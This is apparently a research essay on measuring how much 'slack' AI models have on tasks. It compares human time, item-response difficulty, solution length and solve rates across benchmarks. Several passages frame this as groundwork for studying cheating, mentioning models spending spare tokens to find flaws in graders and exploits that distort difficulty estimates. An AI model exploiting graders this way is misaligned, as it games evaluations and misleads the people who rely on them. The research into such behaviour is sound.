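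For example, a 20-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps (2¹⁰) scores 30, so the search takes about a billion steps to reach its result. A 12-bit program that runs for a billion steps (2³⁰) scores 42, so the search takes about 4,000 times as long even though the program is shorter.

Hernández-Orallo used this idea to define the difficulty of a task. For each policy that performs acceptably, he adds its length to the logarithm of the computation it uses, and the smallest sum is the task's difficulty. This approximates the logarithm of the computation needed to find an acceptable policy. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) prefers Levin's measure, Kt, to plain program length because Kt is computable and is related to the amount of computation a search needs.

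Judging whether a program solves a task acceptably requires a pass mark. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, an animal or program sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. A program that samples ten random points on each panel and picks the lighter panel is right 75% of the time. With a hundred points, it is right 87% of the time. Getting nearly every case right may require a program that recognises and counts the dots, so the task becomes harder when the pass mark rises.

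The definition also works best for a task with many instances. If the task consists only of 6/3, the program "print 2" solves it, and the same program solves 1252/626. A program for random divisions has to divide. Levin, by contrast, considers it an advantage that his measure applies to single problems, such as finding a short proof of Fermat's theorem. Both positions are reasonable, because printing a one-digit answer takes almost no information, while printing a proof usually takes a lot.

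Neither definition gives a practical way to measure the difficulty of a software repair. Hutter notes that enormous constant factors make the search unusable in its current form, and Levin notes that every wasted bit in a program doubles the search time. If a program is 50 bits longer in one programming language than in another, the theory treats the difference as negligible, but the search takes about 10¹⁵ times as long.

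### Short answers that are hard to find

In July 2026, a very short formula disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space at each point. The conjecture, as stated in Tao (2026), *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, claimed that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse the original. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the map fits into one social media post and was easy to check because it was so short. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

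Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected 113 such problems, mostly unsolved, in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Each answer is an explicit object, such as a formula or a graph, that a program can check. Most leading models solve fewer than 10% of the problems.

A long solution can also be easy to find. Renaming a function throughout a large program may change two thousand lines, but a one-line command can do it. Printed length makes this edit look far harder than the Jacobian counterexample. Levin's measure correctly rates it as easy, because the program that generates the edit is short and fast.

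A solver's knowledge shortens the search in the same way. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe and training supplies 80 of them, the solver must search about a million possibilities instead of 10³⁰. Difficulty therefore depends on the solution length that remains after the solver uses everything it already knows, and this length varies with both the task and the solver.

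### Slack as a ratio or a remainder

Let L be the length of a solution and B the budget, in the same unit. Slack could be the remainder B − L or the ratio B/L. Neither is an established measure of slack, and they can rank the same tasks differently, as in this invented example:

| Task | Length L, in tokens | Budget B, in tokens | B − L | B/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 |
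| Software repair | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2 |

The repair has more slack by subtraction, and the mathematics problem has more by division. The two measures can disagree on the order only when the budgets differ, because with a single budget for all tasks, both fall as L rises.

The remainder is better for judging whether a model has room to look for an exploit. If finding a flaw in the grader takes 20,000 tokens, the model has enough left over on the repair but not on the mathematics problem. The ratio is better for judging how many times the model can try again. If each attempt has an even chance of success, ten attempts at the mathematics problem succeed at least once 99.9% of the time, while two attempts at the repair do so 75% of the time. The ratio is also better for comparing domains, because it stays the same when a scaffold triples every count. Its logarithm, log₂(B/L), is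 measured in doublings, like slack computed from human completion time.

A more serious weakness of both formulas is that a budget measures what a model is allowed to use rather than what it can do. A model with a budget of a million tokens has a ratio of 1,000 on a proof that takes 1,000 tokens to write, even if it has no chance of finding the proof.

### The fewest tokens a model needs

One remedy is to define L as the length of the shortest response with which this model gets the answer right. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, call this the token complexity of a question. They gave language models mathematics questions with 31 different instructions, such as "be concise" or "only use numbers", and recorded the length and correctness of each response. On one question, with two exceptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it used more than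 about 53 tokens and wrong when it used fewer. Across models and datasets, a single length threshold for each question correctly classified 90–97% of responses as right or wrong.

This figure overstates the evidence for a threshold. Lee and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same responses they tested it on. If a model gets a question right under every instruction, or wrong under every one, some threshold fits perfectly whether or not length matters. The models also predate today's long-reasoning systems.

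Even so, token complexity is a better measure of what a task requires than the number of tokens a model uses. Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could in principle have kept its accuracy on one benchmark with an average of 172 tokens, though it used 635 when told to think step by step. Using the larger figure for L would make the ratio B/L almost four times too small. When no response to a question succeeds, Lee and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, so the measure can't distinguish hard questions from impossible ones.

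### Thinking longer on problems that a model fails

Most studies of reasoning models report only the number of tokens used, which often rises with difficulty. In *SokoBench* (2026), which uses box-pushing puzzles, token use grew almost linearly with puzzle length. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that harder puzzles take more tokens, but token counts are a poor guide to which model is better. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every difficulty level and used the fewest tokens, while Kimi K2 used the most.

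The relationship between length and difficulty weakens on hard problems. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models wrote longer responses as difficulty increased among easy questions, but not consistently among hard ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models tend to reason for disproportionately long about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

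Models also tend to use more tokens when they fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from 25 models, excluding responses cut off by the token limit. Wrong answers were on average 23% longer, and the gap was widest for the strongest models, at 86% for GPT-5 and 67% for o3. *Medmarks* (2026) reports the same tendency on medical questions. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated logic into a form that a computer can check, and its median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its median successful one.

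Part of this gap probably arises because hard problems take longer and cause more failures, so the gap doesn't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes. But some of the extra tokens are clearly wasted. On longer SokoBench puzzles, models often repeated the same move or thought until they reached the token limit, so their token counts in those cases reflected the limit rather than the puzzle's difficulty.

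Models may also reason less once problems pass a certain difficulty. *SokoBench* cites a 2025 study that found this, although reasoning length increased steadily on its own puzzles. If L is the number of tokens used, such a drop would make the hardest problems appear to leave the model more slack than easier ones. Counting only successful attempts would exclude attempts where the model gave up early, but it would give no value of L for problems the model never solves.

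Spare tokens also help more on some problems than on others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared responses of different lengths to the same questions. On questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. Accuracy stayed high on the easiest questions and low on the hardest at almost any length. Ten thousand spare tokens might turn a failed attempt into a correct one on a question of intermediate difficulty but would do little on the easiest or hardest questions, although B − L counts them the same in every case.

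## Do the four scales agree?

The four scales often put tasks in different orders, so researchers can't choose one for measuring slack just because it is the easiest to use. Human completion time agrees closely with fitted difficulty from item response theory across tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to days, but only loosely within a single benchmark. Solution length increases with fitted difficulty on some benchmarks and decreases with it on others.

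### From fitted difficulty to human time

The most direct comparison comes from BRIDGE, a method Liu and colleagues published in February 2026. They fitted the two-parameter model jointly to pass-or-fail results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, although only about half of the model-task pairs had results. METR had run each model several times on each task, so they counted a pair as a success if at least half of the runs succeeded. They then used the human times for METR's 170 tasks to fit a straight line between difficulty b and the logarithm of human time.

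The line has an R² of 0.81, so fitted difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in log human time. Each extra unit of b corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, or 1.18 doublings. A model with a slack of 2 on the θ − b scale should therefore have a slack of about 2.4 doublings in human time.

In the best-fitting line for predicting difficulty from human time, each doubling of time adds 0.69 units of difficulty. Inverting the published line, which predicts time from difficulty, gives 0.85 units instead and so exaggerates the differences in difficulty between tasks by almost a quarter. The two figures differ because the slopes of the two best-fitting lines multiply to R² rather than to 1.

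Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. If a model's odds of success grow exponentially over the years, the log odds rise by the same amount each year, and so does ability θ. If the length of the tasks that models can handle also grows exponentially, as METR found, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year too. Ability then rises in a straight line with log task length, and difficulty is in the same unit as ability.

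The argument fails if either trend changes pace without the other. Estimates of the doubling time for horizons have fallen from about seven months to under four. Unless growth in θ has sped up to match, the line relating difficulty to log time should bend.

The same issue affects BRIDGE's forecast. Liu and colleagues used their line to convert abilities into time horizons, found that the horizons double about every six months, and present this as independent support for METR's trend. Many of the models came from outside METR's data, but METR's human times set the slope of the line, so the agreement is only partly independent.

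Krsteski and colleagues repeated the fit on 158 tasks and got a factor of 2.23 per unit of difficulty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 2.5. They describe this as a check on their own software. Their data overlap with BRIDGE's, so their result is little evidence of whether the relationship would hold on new tasks.

### Predicting human times on other benchmarks

A better test is whether the line predicts human times for tasks not used to calibrate it. Liu and colleagues tried this on cybersecurity challenges from Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), in which the solver exploits a vulnerability to retrieve a secret string. Cybench has 40 tasks, but the comparison covers only 13, partly because the researchers left out those that no model solved.

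Twelve of the 13 predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time, yet the R² was only 0.45. R² compares the errors with the spread of the recorded times, so it can be low even when the errors are small if the tasks all take people a similar time. With only 13 tasks, one bad prediction can also change R² a lot.

Cybench also measures human time differently from METR. METR averages the times of professionals who succeed, while Cybench uses the time of the first team to solve the challenge. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) relied on similar times. Peters agreed with a reader that they describe the fastest competitors rather than a typical expert, and he thought this could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

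A line calibrated on typical professionals should predict longer times than the fastest team's, so BRIDGE's close match on Cybench is less reassuring than it looks. Judging estimates against the fastest team's times may also be unfair to the methods BRIDGE beat. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to estimate an expert's time from each task's description, and only one of its 13 estimates came within a factor of two of the fastest team's time. Most were too long, but some of them might have been reasonable for a typical expert.

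SWE-bench Verified provides a larger test. Annotators had sorted its 500 software repairs into four bands by how long each would take a human, and BRIDGE put 41.6% of them in the same band as the annotators did.

| Annotated human time | Repairs | Placed correctly by BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |

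Putting every repair in the second band would have been right 52% of the time, but it would not have shown which repairs take longer. BRIDGE's typical predictions did rise from band to band, and its weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23. GPT-5.2's estimates had a kappa of 0.003 and put only 6.6% of repairs in the right band.

Most of BRIDGE's predictions for these repairs were under 15 minutes, so they were often too short. One possible reason is contamination. If a repair was in the models' training data, its fitted difficulty falls while its human time stays the same, so θ − b would show more slack than human time does.

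The results on machine learning competitions are weaker than they look. For each competition in MLE-bench, Liu and colleagues treated submitting a valid entry, beating the median competitor and winning a medal as three separate tasks. BRIDGE predicted that people would take from under a minute to several hours to submit a valid entry, and mostly 4 to 64 hours to win a medal. But every medal-winning entry is also valid, so models could hardly win medals more often than they submit valid entries, and the order of the predictions was close to guaranteed. The predicted times themselves could not be checked because there were no human times to compare them with.

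### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the line should be straight. Using 26 AIs and METR's later suite of 228 tasks, they replaced the line with a smooth curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to straight elsewhere.

Equal steps in log human time therefore don't always mean equal steps in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute one adds little difficulty, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds a lot, even though both multiply the human time by ten.

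To check that the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian divided the suite's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Both versions of the curve they tried had better average scores than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures.

Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from GPT-4's generation. For the strongest models, the curves and the line nearly coincided. That is unsurprising, since a model that solves almost every short task provides little information about which ones are harder. The evidence for the flat stretch therefore comes mainly from older models.

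This result is consistent with BRIDGE's R² of 0.81. Zhao counts 155 tasks that appear in both METR releases, so the two studies largely used the same tasks. R² can also be high even when part of the relationship is flat. Suppose tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 seconds to 30 hours, and difficulty rises steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is constant. With no other source of error, a straight line would still have an R² of about 0.95.

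The flat stretch matters for slack, however. A model with a 40-hour horizon has a slack of 10.2 doublings on a 2-minute task and 6.3 on a 30-minute task. The two tasks are about equally hard for an AI, even though their slack differs by 3.9 doublings. If a researcher used them as the high-slack and low-slack conditions, a finding of equal cheating would be almost meaningless.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, where their data end. It could flatten again or become steeper. The strongest models now have horizons of about a working week, which is past that point, so their capacity lies on a part of the scale where nobody has checked the conversion.

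### Why agreement is weaker within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer found a much weaker relationship in their 17-benchmark corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between fitted difficulty and human time on the 1,676 tasks that have human times. By comparison, BRIDGE's R² of 0.81 is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of 0.90.

These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that both scales put two randomly chosen tasks in the same order. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.90 gives an 86% chance, and a rank correlation of 0.42 gives 64%. Guessing would give 50%, so a rank correlation of 0.42 is not much help when comparing two particular tasks.

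One reason for the difference may be the range of task lengths. Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit with every doubling of human time, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 units. Take a collection in which task lengths have a standard deviation of 4 doublings, so that about two-thirds of tasks are within a factor of 16 of the middle. The correlation is then

4/√(4² + 2²) = 0.89.

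Now take a single benchmark from that collection, where task lengths have a standard deviation of only 1 doubling. The correlation falls to

1/√(1² + 2²) = 0.45.

Time and difficulty have the same relationship in the wide collection as within the benchmark, with the same random variation, but the differences in length are large enough to outweigh that variation only in the wide collection. METR's tasks can show such a strong trend because they range from single computer operations to research projects.

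Krsteski and Meyer also measure agreement within benchmarks, though they present it as a test of prediction. They fitted a line on all but one benchmark and used it to predict human times on the one left out. A rising straight line with one input can't change the order of the tasks, so the result is the rank correlation within the omitted benchmark. It averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across benchmarks. Human time is therefore a fair guide to AI difficulty in some benchmarks and nearly useless in others.

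Range can't be the whole explanation, however. The corpus pools several benchmarks, which should widen the range of lengths, yet its overall correlation is no higher than the average within a benchmark. Less reliable human times may be part of the reason. METR's two releases together contain only 243 different tasks, so most of the 1,676 times must come from elsewhere, and some benchmarks record times only in broad bands. AI may also find tasks of the same human length harder in some benchmarks than in others, and pooling the benchmarks would then weaken the correlation.

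Pooling can also make agreement look better than it is. When Krsteski and Meyer replaced each task's fitted difficulty with its benchmark's average, the rank correlation with the original difficulties was still 0.52 across the whole corpus. That is higher than the figure for human time, even though the averages don't distinguish harder from easier tasks within a benchmark. Krsteski and colleagues found the same problem when predicting difficulty from task descriptions. Their best predictor scored 0.51 on raw difficulties, but the benchmark averages alone scored 0.47. After they put each benchmark's difficulties on a common scale, the predictor scored only 0.30.

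A study of slack and cheating could easily make this mistake by pooling a short, easy benchmark with a long, hard one. The easy benchmark will appear to have more slack on both human time and fitted difficulty. Agreement between the scales would not prevent the error, because any other difference between the benchmarks, such as how easy their graders are to fool, will look like an effect of slack on both.

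### The scales agree more about models than about tasks

Slack has two parts, and the scales agree far better on one of them, ability. Nguyen and Fithian compared the abilities from their item response model with METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.996 after rescaling the abilities. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons even more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own curve did, so they suggest that METR may in effect be measuring ability.

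Some agreement is expected because both measures summarise the same models' results on the same tasks. Errors in the difficulty of individual tasks also tend to cancel when a model attempts hundreds of them. They don't cancel in the slack for a single task, because the subtraction uses only that task's difficulty. When human time and fitted difficulty give different values for slack, the difference therefore comes mostly from their estimates of task difficulty.

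The two scales also imply very different chances of success for what should be the same slack. In BRIDGE, METR's tasks have an average discrimination of 3.92, so one unit of θ − b on a task with that discrimination gives a 98% chance of success. That unit corresponds to 1.18 doublings of human time. On METR's curve, with Claude Opus 4.6's slope of 0.41, 1.18 doublings give a 62% chance.

Most of the difference probably arises because BRIDGE's curve uses each task's fitted difficulty, while METR's uses only the task's length. METR's curve therefore averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length, which makes it much shallower. BRIDGE also turns repeated runs into a single pass or fail, which makes its curves steeper than the models' real success rates would give. Either way, "one doubling of slack" measured in human time is a much weaker guarantee of success than the equivalent figure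 from item response theory.

### Trying to explain what human time misses

Researchers could correct the human times if a few task features explained why some tasks are easier or harder for AI than expected from their length. One analyst tried this on METR's longer software and research tasks. For each task, the analyst calculated the difference between each model's actual success rate and the rate predicted by its time-horizon curve, then averaged the differences across four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5).

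The analyst then put GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment and had it rate about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether an agent can easily check its score, whether it can recover from mistakes, and whether a team could divide the work. Before running the analysis on all the tasks, the analyst picked the three features that seemed most promising. All three had small effects, one in the wrong direction. Only one feature in a wider set, whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on just one of three measures.

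The study doesn't rule out a simple explanation. The analyst checked few of GPT-5.4's ratings by hand, and the tasks were too similar to show some differences that might matter. For example, all of them can be graded automatically, so the study couldn't compare them with tasks that are hard to grade. Errors in the human times would also add noise.

Cheating also distorts fitted difficulties. A model that cheats on one of these tasks scores zero, even if it could have solved the task honestly, so the task looks harder for AI than it is and the model appears to have less slack. The usual bias is the opposite, because a successful exploit makes a task look easy. The direction of the error depends on whether the grader catches the cheating, so anyone comparing fitted difficulties from two benchmarks needs to know how each one scores cheating.

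### Fitted difficulty and solution length

The relationship between solution length and fitted difficulty even changes direction between benchmarks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the one-parameter model separately to six benchmarks, using results from more than 4,000 language models for each. It compared the fitted difficulties with several simpler measures, including the number of characters in the answer and, for two mathematics benchmarks, the number of reasoning steps.

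The strongest correlation with difficulty was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a collection of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the correlation was −0.28, so longer answers went with easier questions. It was also negative on three other sets, from −0.13 to −0.17. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, so an answer is just the text of an option, and its length may have nothing to do with how much work it takes to choose it. A slack formula based on answer length would get the order of such questions wrong more often than chance.

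The number of reasoning steps should be closer to a measure of the work. Its correlation with difficulty was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. This fits the argument that length is a better measure for repetitive work, because most steps in a school problem are simple calculations, whereas a competition problem can depend on one idea.

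On the same MATH problems, difficulty correlates moderately with the number of characters in the answer but not with the number of steps. Kordi and colleagues don't establish why. A long answer may be a complicated expression, which is harder to guess or to write in exactly the form the grader accepts. If so, answer length on MATH partly measures how strict the grader is. A claim that length does or doesn't track difficulty means little unless it specifies the unit of length.

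All these difficulties come from older models on a public leaderboard, and most of them did far less reasoning before answering than current models do. Kordi and colleagues also checked some newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit. When they sorted each set of questions into ten groups by fitted difficulty, the newer models' accuracy fell from each group to the next harder one. The broad order of difficulty therefore held for these models, but this doesn't show that the correlations with length did too. A model that checks its work might no longer find a six-step arithmetic problem harder than a three-step one.

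The length of the task description is an even weaker guide. Krsteski and Meyer used the length of the text describing the task, its environment and the available actions as a baseline for predicting difficulty within benchmarks. Its rank correlation with difficulty was 0.09 on new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.10 on unfamiliar benchmarks, so it would put two tasks in the right order only about 53% of the time. Description length also differs from solution length, since a one-line request can require months of work. Researchers who need a quick substitute might still be tempted to use it because it is available for every task before anyone attempts it.

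### Fitted difficulty and success rates

Under the one-parameter model, a task's success rate across many models and its fitted difficulty give the same order if every model attempts every task equally often, because the estimate of b then depends only on how many attempts at the task succeeded. The two orders can differ when different models attempt different tasks.

The earlier example with three models shows why. Model A solved task 1 on half of its attempts, and the stronger model C solved task 3 on half of its own. If these were the only results on the two tasks, both would have a success rate of 50%, even though task 3 is harder by 2.2 logits. Item response theory can account for this difference using the two models' results on other tasks, but a plain success rate can't.

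Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with a simpler method they used for comparison. They took the log odds of each task's success rate across whichever models had tried it, and calibrated these against METR's human times. On Cybench, only 2 of the method's 13 predictions came within a factor of two of the recorded time, and the R² was −1.37, which means the predictions were worse than giving every task the average time.

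The predicted times were too short, as one would expect from the models tested. METR's results include models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which lowered the success rates on its tasks. The Cybench results come mostly from much newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the same success rate there reflects a harder task. The calibration treated the two rates as equal and therefore underestimated the time. Slack figures would be distorted in the same way, because every model would appear to have a lot of slack on a benchmark that only strong models attempt.

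Fitted difficulty and many-model averages both differ from a base solve rate. If half of the models always solve a task and the other half never do, the average is 50%, which would suggest a requirement of 0.69 nats. The requirement is actually zero for a base model that always solves the task, while training may have no success to reinforce if the base model never solves it.

Under the one-parameter model, there is an exact relationship between fitted difficulty and the requirement for a base model of ability θ:

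−ln p = ln(1 + e^(b − θ)).

In theory, then, the two scales always agree on the order of tasks, although −ln p hardly separates the easy ones.

Actual models don't follow the formula this neatly, because a task can be unusually easy or hard for one family of models. Researchers who want to know how much optimization a model's training needs should measure that model's solve rate directly.

### Human time, solve rates and length

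METR's curve also suggests a way to convert between human time and the base solve rate. For tasks much longer than the base model's horizon, the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of task length, so the requirement in nats should rise by about the same amount. With a slope of 0.41, a base model with a one-hour horizon would have a 16% chance of solving a 16-hour task, so the requirement would be 1.8 nats.

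Converting from human time systematically understates the average requirement when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model solves one task 99.9% of the time and another of the same length 0.1% of the time. Their average success rate is 50%, which converts to 0.69 nats. Converted separately, the tasks require almost 0 and 6.9 nats, an average of 3.5. The difference arises because the logarithm gives great weight to low success rates, which averaging hides. The error is largest when success depends heavily on something other than length. GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon were mostly all-or-nothing, which is close to this example.

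Human time and solution length should agree best when people work through a task at a steady pace. Ord relied on something like this when he used human minutes in place of steps to explain METR's results. The two scales can differ because human time includes waiting and searching, which don't add to the length of the finished solution. A person may spend an hour waiting for a program to finish and then type three commands, or spend a day looking for an idea that fits in one line.

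Counting an agent's tokens or actions would capture some of the searching, but *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* found only a weak link between token use and experts' difficulty ratings. Zhao raises a related problem for theories that treat human minutes as steps. In his experiments, longer tasks begin like shorter ones, but a two-hour software task need not begin like a one-hour task, so whether an hour of human time contains similar work in both remains to be tested.

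### Correlations for each pair

The last column below gives the approximate chance that both measures put two randomly chosen tasks in the same order, assuming bell curves and no ties. BRIDGE's figure for METR's tasks is an ordinary correlation, and the others are rank correlations. A dash means that none of these studies gives a correlation for that pair.

| Pair of measures | Tasks | Correlation | Same order |
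|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted difficulty and human time | METR's 170 tasks (Liu and colleagues) | 0.90 | 86% |
| Fitted difficulty and human time | 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks (Krsteski and Meyer) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Fitted difficulty and human time | within one benchmark, on average (Krsteski and Meyer) | 0.46 | 66% |
| Fitted difficulty and answer length | MATH (Kordi and colleagues) | 0.56 | 70% |
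| Fitted difficulty and answer length | MMLU-Pro (Kordi and colleagues) | −0.28 | 41% |
| Fitted difficulty and reasoning steps | GSM8K (Kordi and colleagues) | 0.49 | 67% |
| Fitted difficulty and reasoning steps | MATH (Kordi and colleagues) | −0.08 | 47% |
| Fitted difficulty and base solve rate | – | – | – |
| Human time and base solve rate | – | – | – |
| Human time and solution length | – | – | – |
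| Base solve rate and solution length | – | – | – |

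## Comparing slack across coding, mathematics and agentic tasks

Coding, mathematics and computer-use tasks usually come from separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty scale. A difficulty of 1.5 on a coding benchmark can't be compared directly with 1.5 on a mathematics benchmark, just as 20 degrees Celsius can't be compared directly with 20 degrees Fahrenheit. Comparing them requires a way to convert one scale to the other, and working out that conversion is called linking.

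### What a link needs

Item response theory can link two benchmarks only if they share tasks or solvers. Suppose both benchmarks contain the same task, and separate fits put its difficulty at 0.5 on the first scale and 2.0 on the second. If the units match, subtracting 1.5 from every figure on the second scale puts both benchmarks on the first scale. If the benchmarks share a solver instead, the difference between its two ability estimates gives the amount to subtract.

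Two versions of a coding benchmark often share tasks, but a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark rarely do. Linking their difficulty scales therefore depends on solvers that attempted both, and on the assumption that each solver has the same ability in both domains. If those solvers were coding specialists, the mathematics problems would be rated harder than they would be with a more balanced group.

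Comparing one model's slack in two domains doesn't always require a link. In the one-parameter model, slack is the log odds of success, which don't depend on where either scale has its zero. A link is needed to compare the difficulties of tasks in different domains, or to estimate a model's slack in a domain where nobody has tested it.

### Four coding benchmarks on one scale

Ge and colleagues linked four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, and GSO, which asks agents to make programs run faster. Different leaderboards rarely test the same agent, but they often test the same model in different scaffolds. Ge and colleagues therefore gave the model and the scaffold separate abilities and added them:

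P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

A model that appears on two leaderboards now helps to link them even if its scaffold changed. The simplification made predictions only slightly less accurate. On results that Ge and colleagues had left out of the fit, the AUC was at most 0.005 lower than when every agent had its own ability.

The average difficulty was −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. An agent has 3.8 logits less slack on an average GSO task than on an average SWE-bench Verified task, which makes its odds of success about 44 times lower. The true gap may be larger, because the fit excluded tasks that no agent solved, and a hard benchmark probably has more of them.

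The scaffold abilities are less reliable. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data, and those paired with a strong model tend to get high ability estimates. SWE-bench Pro and GSO also ran every model in a fixed scaffold. If a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, raising its ability and all that benchmark's difficulties by the same amount changes no prediction. The agent's slack would stay the same, but the data couldn't show whether low slack came from hard tasks or a weak scaffold.

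Estimating slack on a benchmark before anyone has run it is harder still. Ge and colleagues left out a whole benchmark and predicted its tasks' difficulties from features such as how much specialist knowledge they require. Their best predictor had an AUC of 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with about 0.91 on both for a fit that included the benchmark's results. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

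Because all four benchmarks test coding, this scale can't show how a software repair compares with an olympiad problem.

### Why standardizing within each benchmark doesn't help

Researchers can standardize a benchmark's task difficulties by subtracting the average from each and dividing by the standard deviation. This suits comparisons within a single benchmark, such as Krsteski and Meyer's search for tasks with distorted difficulties, but it may not put different benchmarks on a common scale.

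However, standardizing removes the information needed to compare slack between benchmarks. On the scale from Ge and colleagues, an agent with a total ability of 3 has a 98% chance of solving an average SWE-bench Verified task and a 52% chance of solving an average GSO task. Standardizing gives both tasks a difficulty of 0, so the agent's slack, which is its ability minus the task's difficulty, is the same on both.

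Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the unit. One standardized unit multiplies the odds of success by 1.6 on a benchmark whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and by 7.4 on one with a standard deviation of 2 logits.

### Epoch's index of whole benchmarks

Epoch links a much wider range of tests, including coding, mathematics and image understanding. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

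score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of a task. Shared models provide the links, so Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They fixed the origin and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

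One could treat C − D as a model's slack on a benchmark, where zero slack means a score of 50%. The unit is hard to interpret, but Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Their formula makes one unit of capability worth 5.3 doublings of the horizon. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so GPT-5 has about 5.6 doublings more slack than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian note that time horizons have a familiar unit, but Epoch can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't need to know how long tasks take humans.

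The index can't measure slack on individual tasks because it uses only average scores. A model whose C − D is zero may still have much slack on some of the benchmark's tasks and none on others.

Difficulty estimates are also less reliable for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think theirs are too high, because few models have done well on these benchmarks yet. A model's slack on a new benchmark would therefore look too small, and would grow as stronger models' results came in, even if the model hadn't changed.

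### What a single ability number hides

A task shows differential item functioning if solvers with the same overall ability but from different groups have different chances of success on it. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never watched cricket, even if they are just as good at arithmetic. Paquin and Jain tested for this by comparing model families on MMLU.

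Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole benchmarks, though they don't use the term. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different skills. They also cite Greg Burnham, who found that benchmark scores mostly reflect general capability plus a second factor he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

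Such differences also appear within one domain. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 108 long computer-use tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both earned about 49% of the available credit overall. GPT-5.5 led 51% to 44% on tasks that require visual precision. Opus 4.7 led 52% to 43% on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user a question, although there were only six.

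Measuring slack with a single ability number can produce a large error. Suppose a model's coding ability is 1 logit above its overall ability and its mathematical ability is 1 logit below. If a coding task and a mathematics problem are equally difficult, slack calculated from overall ability is the same on both, but the model's odds of success are 7.4 times higher on the coding task.

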